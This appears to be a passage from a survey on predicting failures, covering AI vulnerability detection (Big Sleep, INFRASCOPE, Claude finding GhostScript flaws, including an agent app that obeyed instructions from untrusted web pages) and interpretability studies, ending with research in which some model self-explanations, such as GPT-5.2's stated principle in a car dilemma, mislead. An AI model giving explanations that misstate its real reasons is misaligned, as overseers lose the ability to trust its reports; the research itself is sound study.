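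Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, fine-tuned three such networks on each of three datasets. They tested all of them on 18,864 functions from one of the datasets, BigVul, of which about 1,000 were vulnerable. They scored the networks by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall R (the share of real flaws that the network reports):

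F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Dataset used for fine-tuning | CodeBERT | LineVul | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Devign | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| PrimeVul | 0.17 | below 0.01 | 0.29 |

Labelling every function as vulnerable would give 100% recall, about 5% precision and an F1 of about 0.10. The networks trained on Devign were therefore hardly better than a program that ignores the code.

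Poor training data explains part of this. Earlier research found that only 24% of the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign really are. But networks trained on PrimeVul, a dataset built to have accurate labels and no duplicates, also did badly on BigVul. The scores of 0.91 and 0.93 may also be inflated, because near-duplicate functions can appear in both the training and test data.

Pintore and colleagues also investigated which lines led a network to its answer. They gave each line a relevance between 0 and 1, using four different methods, and compared these values with the lines that were really flawed:

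alignment = Σ min(relevance, truth) / Σ max(relevance, truth)

Here truth is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other. Suppose a function has five lines with relevances of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0, and only the third is flawed. The alignment is 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.6 + 0), or about 0.11, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

The networks trained on BigVul scored between 0.08 and 0.12, whichever method the researchers used. Even CodeT5, with an F1 of 0.93, seems to have relied mostly on harmless lines. But a network's score also falls when it relies on a line that helps explain the flaw but isn't marked as flawed in the dataset, such as the line that sets the size of a storage space.

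In one example from Pintore and colleagues, a function was vulnerable because it used strcpy, a command that copies text without limiting its length. A CodeBERT network trained on Devign correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but gave high relevance to a line with a different copying command, memcpy. Among 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, 766 contained memcpy and only 36 contained strcpy. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to associate memcpy with vulnerability, which would be a shortcut. To confirm this, they would also need to know how often memcpy appears in Devign's harmless functions.

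A detector that examines one function at a time often misses the cause of a vulnerability. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,000 real vulnerabilities and found that 70% involved code in more than one function.

Language-model agents have an advantage here because they can search a whole project and follow data from one file to another. By 2026 they were finding real flaws in projects they hadn't been trained to label, but they still made many mistakes. In a test on 20 projects, 39% of the flaws a general agent reported were real, compared with 77% for a system designed for variant analysis. These figures can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above, because the tests used different code and counted misses differently.

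### Big Sleep and the GhostScript flaw

Big Sleep, an AI agent developed by Google DeepMind and the security research team Google Project Zero, had an early success in 2024. Project Zero gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had not fixed. One field in SQLite normally holds a column number but can also hold the special value −1, and the agent found a function that did not handle −1 correctly. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

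This was only partly a prediction from a known cause. The flaw was loosely related to the change the agent had started from. The agent's account of what might go wrong was vague, and it explained the cause clearly only after the program crashed, so the clear explanation was an accommodation. Project Zero also tried fuzzing, or running the program on huge numbers of random inputs, and did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. But the team thought a fuzzer designed for that program would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

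In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 predicted a flaw before confirming it with a crash. They gave the model the code of GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, along with standard tools but no special instructions for using them. The model tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the record of past changes and found one that fixed a security flaw. After working out what the fix did, it checked other places that used the same function and found one that lacked the same protection. Finally, it made a file that crashed GhostScript there.

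Carlini and colleagues describe two other flaws that the model found by different kinds of reasoning. In OpenSC, which handles data from smart cards, the model searched for commands that often cause trouble and found a place where the program joined pieces of text without checking that the result would fit. This required general knowledge of risky code but no description of an earlier flaw.

The model found that CGIF, which processes images, relies on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. That is nearly always true, but the model worked out that the compression method can occasionally make data larger. This is closer to predicting a failure from a mechanism, because the model identified the rare conditions under which the assumption fails. Carlini and colleagues note that ordinary testing could run every line of the program and still miss the flaw.

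### INFRASCOPE

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested variant analysis across many projects in AI infrastructure, the software that people use to train models, run them and connect them to other tools. Different teams often write programs for the same job, so they may make the same mistake without copying each other's code.

One example began with a known flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a program for fine-tuning models. A user can have it load an add-on from another location, and it opens the file without checking that the contents are safe. Another program, ms-swift, has the same flaw. But LLaMA-Factory passes the file's location directly from one function to the next, while ms-swift puts the location into a command that starts a separate process. A tool that searches for the same chain of functions could therefore miss the flaw in ms-swift, even though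 the cause is the same.

Dong and colleagues' system, INFRASCOPE, works in three steps:

1. It describes the known flaw, including what triggers it, how outside data reaches the dangerous operation, which check is missing and who has to control the data. It also divides the new project into modules according to what they do.
2. It inspects the modules that do the same job as the flawed ones, followed by modules directly connected to them and then the rest. It keeps notes so that it does not repeat work or forget rejected ideas.
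3. It checks whether each suspected flaw is real, if possible by triggering it in an isolated copy of the program.

The researchers started from eight known flaws and searched 20 projects. They compared INFRASCOPE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which searches for patterns in code and uses a language model to filter the results. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout.

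| | INFRASCOPE | Claude Code | Vulnhalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| False reports | 7 | 39 | 16 |
| Real flaws missed | 45 | 44 | 59 |
| Precision | 77% | 39% | 38% |
| Recall | 35% | 36% | 14% |
| Text processed (millions of tokens) | 52 | 384 | 15 |

INFRASCOPE found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code, with less than a fifth of the false reports and about a seventh of the text. In these tests and a separate case study, it found more than 20 previously unknown flaws. The projects' developers have acknowledged 11 of them.

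Dong and colleagues trace 12 of the 24 real flaws to the LLaMA-Factory flaw alone, and they occurred in just three projects. The 24 are therefore not independent successes, and an account of that one mistake may explain half of them.

The seven false reports show that even after an experiment establishes what a program does, someone still has to decide whether its developers intended it. In most of them, INFRASCOPE had confirmed that the dangerous operation could run, but the program was supposed to allow it. For example, one program is meant to run code that an authorised user types in, which would be a serious flaw if a stranger could do it.

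Most of the misses occurred because INFRASCOPE never inspected the relevant code. The researchers allowed only three rounds of inspection per project. When they allowed more, INFRASCOPE reported some of the missed flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. Such a miss is weak evidence about whether the system understands the cause.

The case study tested transfer within one project, OpenClaw, which runs AI agents. In the known flaw, a safety check interpreted a command differently from the software that ran it. INFRASCOPE found a similar problem in the handling of commands and another in the permissions for voice chat. It then moved into irrelevant parts of the project, and found a third flaw, in which an app accepted instructions from untrusted web pages, only after the researchers corrected its list of modules.

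### Other explanations for the successes

A system can find variants of a flaw without understanding its cause if the new code closely resembles the old. The GhostScript flaw was in the same program as the earlier one and involved the same function. A text search would have listed every place that used the function, and a person could have checked each for the missing protection. Carlini and colleagues do not report comparing the system with this kind of search.

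Resemblance is a less likely explanation for INFRASCOPE's results, because many of its successes were in separately developed projects. Vulnhalla, whose patterns came from the types of the eight known flaws, served as a partial control for matching and found only 10 real flaws. But the comparison included no existing tools for finding copied or slightly altered code, so it does not show how many of the 24 flaws they would have found.

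A general search for bugs could also find variants of a known flaw, because many projects contain the same mistakes. Dong and colleagues collected 251 published vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. Eleven of them, in seven different projects, let an outsider choose a web address that the program then visits. When a mistake is this common, an agent that looks for the usual mistakes will find some flaws that match a known one, even if no one has told it about that one.

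The comparison with Claude Code cannot rule this out, because Claude Code was also told the type of each known flaw and how data reached the dangerous operation. The researchers did not run either system without a known flaw. The results show that INFRASCOPE's procedure is more precise and cheaper than a general agent's, but not how much the account of the flaw contributed. Triggering the suspected flaws in an isolated copy may explain much of the difference in precision.

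The GhostScript case is a little closer to such a control, because the same model had searched without the old fix and failed to find the flaw. But this was a single attempt, and the model might have found the flaw if it had kept reading.

Unreported misses are another problem. Carlini and colleagues report confirming more than 500 serious flaws, but not how often the model wrongly predicted a variant. Project Zero likewise describes one successful run and does not say how many of the other changes yielded no variant. If an agent checks 200 old fixes for variants and finds one, the success may show persistence more than understanding.

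Dong and colleagues count misses, but only among the suspected flaws they pooled from the three tools. The count leaves out any flaw that no tool raised, so the true recall could be well below 35%. The pool contains 69 real flaws, but the tools' correct reports add up to only 59, so at least ten must have entered the pool in some other way, perhaps because a tool raised them and then rejected them.

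An examiner could address all of this by planting flaws in a set of programs, so that the number of misses is known. Some programs should contain the same mistake in very different code, and others should contain similar code that is safe. The examiner would then run the same agent several times with different information. In an invented example, ten of 40 programs contain the flaw:

| Information given to the agent | Flaws found, out of 10 | False reports |
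|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier flaws | 4 | 6 |
| An explanation of an unrelated flaw | 4 | 7 |
| The old flawed code, without an explanation | 5 | 9 |
| An explanation of the old flaw's cause | 9 | 1 |

The agent finds four of the flaws by general searching, five when it also has old code to compare with, and nine when it also has the explanation. The explanation removes most of the false reports too, so the agent must be using it. But if a person wrote the explanation, the result shows only that the agent can apply an explanation of the cause. To test whether the agent can also form one, the examiner would need to have it write the explanation from the old code and its patch, then give that explanation to a fresh copy of the agent. INFRASCOPE writes its own description of each known flaw, but the researchers also give it the path by which outside data reaches the dangerous operation.

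### Scoring the cause as well as the verdict

Sun and colleagues' benchmark, ChainVul, tests whether an AI reports the right cause. For each of its 1,000 vulnerabilities, it includes the flawed code, the fixed code and a "root cause chain". The chain lists the lines essential to the flaw and the conditions under which it occurs.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, one function calls another to allocate memory. If the amount requested is zero, the second function returns nothing, and the first then tries to use memory it does not have. The same code contains a separate flaw of the same type, involving a different variable. Many scoring methods would credit an AI that reports only the second flaw with finding the first, because it named the right function and the right type of mistake. ChainVul would not, because the report leaves out essential lines. But it does accept reports that trace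 the problem forwards or backwards, as long as they identify the same cause.

To measure how much this matters, Sun and colleagues had people judge 400 reports from four models, then compared two automatic scoring methods with those judgments. The first accepted any report of a flaw, whatever its reasoning. The second used GPT-5.5 to compare each report with the root cause chain.

| Model that wrote the reports | Agreement when any report counts | Agreement when the cause must match |
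|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 40% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% |

Counting any report as correct was therefore a poor way to tell whether a model had found the flaw. Checking the cause was considerably better, but the results still differed from human judgments for between a fifth and a third of the reports. GPT-5.5 also judged its own reports, which could have favoured it. Human judges ranked the four models in the same order, so this probably did not affect the ranking.

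The fixed code provides a second check. A model that reports the same flaw in both versions has failed to detect that the patch removed it. If it does this for every pair, its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is still 0.67. Sun and colleagues therefore also use paired accuracy, on which this model scores 0. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model reports the flaw in the flawed version but not in the fixed one.

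They also investigated why agents miss flaws. In a sample of 100 vulnerabilities, the agents had read 96% of the essential lines for flaws they found and 87% for flaws they missed. Showing them only the relevant code helped very little. Unlike INFRASCOPE, these agents had usually looked in the right place but failed to recognise what the code would do.

ChainVul's vulnerabilities are public and the models may have read about them during training, so it does not test them on unseen systems. But its scoring would also work for newly discovered variants. An agent would have to state the cause before it ran the program, and people could compare its statement with the cause developers establish when they fix the flaw. Big Sleep's vague first explanation would then have counted against it, even though the crash was real.

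## Explanations of neural networks, tested on unseen inputs and networks

A neural network is also a system with parts and dependencies, which interpretability researchers try to identify. They can test an explanation formed on familiar inputs by using it to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar ones, and perhaps what other networks will do.

### Attention heads and ablation

A transformer splits text into tokens and processes them in layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then passes on information from them in those proportions. If a network is continuing "the keys to the cabinet", a head that puts 0.8 of its weight on "keys" mostly passes on information about that word, which helps the network predict "are" rather than "is".

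To find out what a head does, researchers often disable it and see what changes, a method called ablation. They may set the head's output to zero, make it attend equally to every token, or replace its attention pattern with its average pattern.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes explanations of other networks and runs experiments to check them. One experiment tested Pythia-1B, a small language model, on questions about people with mistaken beliefs, such as James, who believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Setting one attention head's output to zero cut the model's accuracy on what these people believe from 86% to 34%. The model still answered 71% of the questions about the real facts correctly, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

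The result is strong evidence that the model used this head to answer questions about beliefs, but weaker evidence that the head has the same function in other kinds of text. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature of a model's internal activity that correlated with refusing requests, but the finding did not hold in ordinary web text.

### Two rules for brackets

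Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs can reveal how it will treat unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
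- Under the nesting rule, it must also never have more closing than opening brackets at any point, reading from the left.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | valid | valid | training |
| `()))` | invalid | invalid | training |
| `())(()` | valid | invalid | test only |

The last string has three brackets of each kind, but a running count exposes the problem:

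| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third bracket closes something that was never opened. Li and colleagues call a position where the count is below zero a violation.

The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of heads, random starting values, order of training examples and weight decay, a setting that pushes the numbers in a network towards zero during training. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they classified the 1,000 test strings differently. Sixty-six networks classified every test string as valid, as the counting rule requires. Under the nesting rule, every test string is invalid, and 28 networks classified at least 90% of them that way, though only three did so for all of them.

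Another 18 networks used a rule that the researchers had not planned for, and classified a test string as valid if it began with an opening bracket. These networks cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay.

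### Predicting the rule from attention

The researchers then looked at how each head divided its attention when the network reached the end of a familiar string. Some heads separated violations from the other positions by giving one group more attention than the other. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

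There were two main types of attention head. Violation-detecting heads always gave more attention to the violations. Sign-matching heads did so only if the last position was itself a violation, and otherwise gave more attention to the rest of the string. In `())(()`, where the last bracket is not a violation, a violation-detecting head would give more attention to the third bracket and a sign-matching head would give more to the other five.

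No one-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of the networks that did this, 68% had such a head, so the absence of one was a less reliable sign that a network would not follow the rule.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting which networks would follow the nesting rule. The first looked for hierarchical heads. The second used general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight, that don't refer to nesting. The third used only the training settings (number of layers, number of heads and weight decay). The table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

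| Information used | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The third method works like a matching control, because it assumes that a network will behave like others trained the same way. It gave the best predictions for familiar settings but was almost useless for new ones, where looking inside the network helped. But the general statistics did at least as well as the hierarchical heads in both tests, so the idea that these heads track nesting made the prediction easier to understand but not more accurate.

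### A head that predicts a rule and hinders it

If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network worse at following it. Li and colleagues disabled every head in a network by making it attend equally to all earlier positions. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average. On the test strings, networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads became better. Disabling one head at a time had the same effects, but weaker.

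For this comparison, the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. The choice of strings matters because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to make networks with either type of head worse at following the nesting rule. The heads that hindered the rule were therefore not exactly the ones used for the predictions in the table, but they were still a sign of nesting, since heads classified on the test strings predicted the rule about as well.

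The effects of ablation on familiar and test strings were weakly related, with a correlation of 0.24. If ablating a part changes nothing on familiar data, that is therefore weak evidence that the part doesn't matter, because the network may have a backup that works on those data and fails elsewhere.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main one. The results differ for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," where moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

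Here the researchers looked for heads that attended to the main auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the test sentences. This is only a modest success, because the reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 networks did the same. Disabling these heads barely changed the networks' behaviour.

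### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues defend instrumentalism, the philosophical view that the aim of a scientific model is to predict observations. On this view, hierarchical heads are useful if they indicate how a network will treat new strings, whether or not they produce its answers. They point out that geneticists often work with correlations too, such as the one between red hair and people's response to painkillers. They add that interventions can also mislead. For example, editing a gene can trigger a cell's defences against cancer, so the cells that survive may be unusual.

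Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that a trustworthy explanation should reflect the processes that produce a network's outputs. Since nobody knows the correct explanation in advance to check a proposed one against, they suggest checking whether different methods of explanation agree. But several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they also require each method to give consistent explanations across related cases. They allow different kinds of explanation for different purposes, and accept that someone deciding whether to trust a prediction may need less detail than someone repairing the network.

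Sign-matching heads may help predict a network's behavior without causing it, much as a barometer helps forecast the weather. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads could be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. This is still a causal claim, but it places the cause in training.

A reliable sign is enough for choosing which of 100 networks to use, but not for changing a network. Adding sign-matching heads would not make a network follow the nesting rule, just as turning a barometer's needle would not change the weather. A sign can also stop working when its link to what it predicts breaks. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 for networks with unfamiliar settings suggests that this link is weaker in some settings than in others.

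### Using causes to predict errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the other side in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B, a language model, had answered a question correctly after they changed something that should not matter.

One task asked whether an item costs between two amounts, such as $3 and $9. The model has to compare the price with both limits and answer yes if it falls between them. Earlier research had located the parts of a model's activity that hold intermediate results like these. Researchers find these parts by copying some of the activity from one question into the model while it answers another. If that activity holds the result of the comparison with the lower limit, the model's answer should change exactly as if that result had changed.

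Huang and colleagues used the same operation to predict errors, in a method they call counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model answers a question with prices in lira instead of dollars. The researchers copy the relevant activity from the lira question into several dollar questions that they know the model answers correctly. If the resulting answers match what the proposed mechanism predicts, they predict that the model also answered the lira question correctly.

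They compared this with two kinds of method that don't need an explanation of the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a simple program trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activity at the last token of the question. The table gives the AUC for one change to each of the five tasks. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions of the score.

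| Task | Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Another currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to | Names from another language | 0.997 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts | Another language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Multiple-choice questions | A distracting addition | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
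| Following an instruction | Longer text | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of ten such changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest for comparing prices and identifying people, tasks whose steps researchers know well, and smaller for the multiple-choice questions, which have little in common beyond their format.

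This advantage did not appear on familiar questions. With prices in dollars, the probe at the last token had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.63, much as the networks trained on X-rays did worse when the chest drains were missing.

The method also depends on how researchers read the model's output. A version that compared the first few tokens of the answers, instead of identifying which answer they expressed, scored only 0.62 on the lira questions.

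Not every cause of a model's answer helps predict its errors. Huang and colleagues found activity in early layers that strongly affected the answers but was a poor sign of whether they were right or wrong, probably because the model computes this activity correctly in both cases.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two groups predicted different things. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network had learned, and a side effect of learning the rule can reveal that. Huang and colleagues predicted when one model would make a mistake, which depends on whether the steps that normally produce a right answer have worked this time.

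### Misleading a character counter

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used an explanation to construct inputs that would make a model fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a limited line width. This is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives a list of tokens without the visual layout that shows how long a line is.

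In one of their examples, each line can hold 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring the total to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit, with a total of 46.

Gurnee and colleagues traced the decision through several steps:

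1. Heads in the first layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters and correct for unusually long or short tokens.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
3. The model compares the remaining room with the length of the word it plans to write next.

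The researchers checked the first step by removing the part of the model's activity that holds the count. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break was due and changed little elsewhere. Replacing the count with a different one changed whether the model started a new line.

They then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Normally, these heads find the start of a line by attending to the previous line break. In records of code changes, some of them also attend to the symbols @@, which mark a place where it can make sense to restart the count. This suggested that putting @@ in the middle of an ordinary sentence would disrupt the count.

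When the researchers inserted @@ into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a line break. They also tried 180 other pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and the model's top prediction usually remained a line break. A few pairs were highly disruptive, and most of these, like @@, come from program code. In general, pairs that received more attention from the counting heads disrupted the prediction more.

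This is close to a scorable failure prediction because it specified the input, the error and the heads responsible. The comparison with other pairs makes it more convincing, since any odd characters might have disrupted the model's output a little. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew that these heads attended to @@ in code, so they were predicting a known behavior in a new setting. They tested the other pairs on a single passage, and they found the link between distraction and damage in the results rather than predicting it for each pair.

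It is also uncertain how far the explanation extends to other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several on lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma 2 models predicted between 71% and 78% of the line breaks, while GPT-2 models predicted at most 20%. Size was not the main reason for the gap, because Pythia-410m predicted 64%, far more than the largest GPT-2 model, which is bigger. Most of the models contained a clear signal of the position in the line, but it was never strongest in the first two layers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku does most of its counting. T-Tech measured this signal but did not alter it, so these results do not show that the models use it to break lines, or that @@ would disrupt their predictions.

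### Rival explanations of the same networks

Researchers have trained many small networks on the same mathematical task and disagreed about how the networks solve it. The task uses the 120 possible shuffles of five cards. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network receives two shuffles and must name that single one. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, is another example.

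Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations, which replace each operation with a table of numbers called a matrix. Multiplying two matrices then corresponds to combining two operations. On a clock, the matrices are rotations. Nine hours is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150, which together make 420 degrees, or one full turn and 60 degrees, the angle for two o'clock. In their account, a network given a and b picks the answer c that makes this number largest:

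tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The total is largest when c equals a followed by b, because undoing c then puts everything back where it started.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design but came to a different conclusion. They proposed that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 only if m and k are the same.

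A single neuron can check this by giving each place a value, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracting the value for k from the value for m. The result is zero exactly when the places match. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and together such checks identify the combined shuffle.

To test this account, Stander and colleagues made changes to 128 networks and measured the effects:

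| Change | Effect expected from the account | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 99.99% |
| Exchange the values for the first and second shuffles | failure | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets of values | none | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | failure | 0% |
| Treat negative results as positive | improvement | 100% |

The last and most surprising change removed a limitation of the neurons. They normally output zero whenever the result is negative, so a single neuron cannot tell some mismatches from a match. The change should help, and it reduced the networks' average error from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argued that the rival account did not predict this, and that most of the evidence for that account fit theirs equally well.

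These results are weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes to a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The coset account could pass this test even when it was false, so the test was not severe in Mayo's sense.

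### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

New inputs could not distinguish between the explanations either, because there are only 14,400 pairs of shuffles and the trained networks get essentially all of them right. Wu and colleagues therefore asked how much of a network's accuracy they could prove from each explanation without checking every pair. For each one, they built an idealised network that worked exactly as the explanation described, then calculated how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised network's.

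Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above every other answer. If the real network's gaps between the right answer and the others can differ from this by at most 4 points, it must also choose the right answer. If they can differ by 15 points, the explanation can't guarantee that the real network chooses the right answer, even if it does.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 new networks. From the coset account, they could guarantee only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. The representation account did not describe the neurons' calculation in enough detail for them to derive a guarantee. They then proposed an account that combines the two. In this account, each neuron uses a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, but applies it to a small set of points that the shuffles only rearrange, which is why the neuron's values are constant on cosets.

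Using this account, the researchers could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. They could guarantee nothing for about half of the networks. Looking inside the networks, they found that 45 did not work as the new account describes. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

The new account also explains why networks learn one of two equally large representations much more often than the other. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

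A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation because it is calculated from the numbers inside the network. The calculation assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so a low guarantee is weaker evidence against the explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account describes something real about the neurons, though it does not fully explain how the neurons work together.

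The results also show that extending an explanation from one network to another is risky. All 100 networks had the same design, the same task and nearly perfect accuracy, but almost half did not fit the best explanation available.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more general description of what different networks have in common when they do addition on a clock with n hours. On a 12-hour clock, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify an hour. For example, 9 + 5 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 both times, and 2 is the only hour that does the same. The paper proposes that networks combine several partial answers of this kind, using sets of numbers that only approximate cosets (here, sets of hours that share a remainder). This description fitted every network design tested, although the detailed calculations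 could differ greatly. A more general description covers more networks, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen when someone changes a particular neuron.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) starts from the training process instead and proves what kind of representation a simple two-layer network will learn for a group. The result applies to networks that nobody has trained yet. However, it assumes that the training data includes every pair, so there are no unseen inputs on which the network could fail.

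### Whether a model's own explanation predicts its answers

Language models can also explain themselves, but their explanations may not describe what they did, as the example of Claude adding 36 and 59 showed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-explanations nevertheless help predict what a model will do next.

They started with data on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, along with moral dilemmas about which people a car should hit. The test had four steps:

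1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.
3. A second model, the predictor, forecasts the first model's answer to the new case. It does this once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well.
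4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers check both forecasts.

They measured the benefit of the explanations as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25, or 28%. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative gain.

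Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The gain by subject ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle would have kept the car going straight in both cases, so it could not have been the whole reason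 for the first answer.

An explanation might also help for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. If a doctor predicts heart disease, another doctor can probably guess why, and that guess may help predict the first doctor's next diagnosis. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
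|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, which is evidence that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks. But the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain seems to come from reasons any capable model would give for the same answer.

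Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always answer the same question the same way. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models each question many times to estimate the highest gain a perfect predictor could achieve. This was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

The main experiment used only yes-or-no questions, and the new cases were close to the original ones. The models also had no obvious incentive to hide their reasoning, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to deceive someone. Even in this setting, the gain is an average, and some explanations still mislead the people who rely on them.

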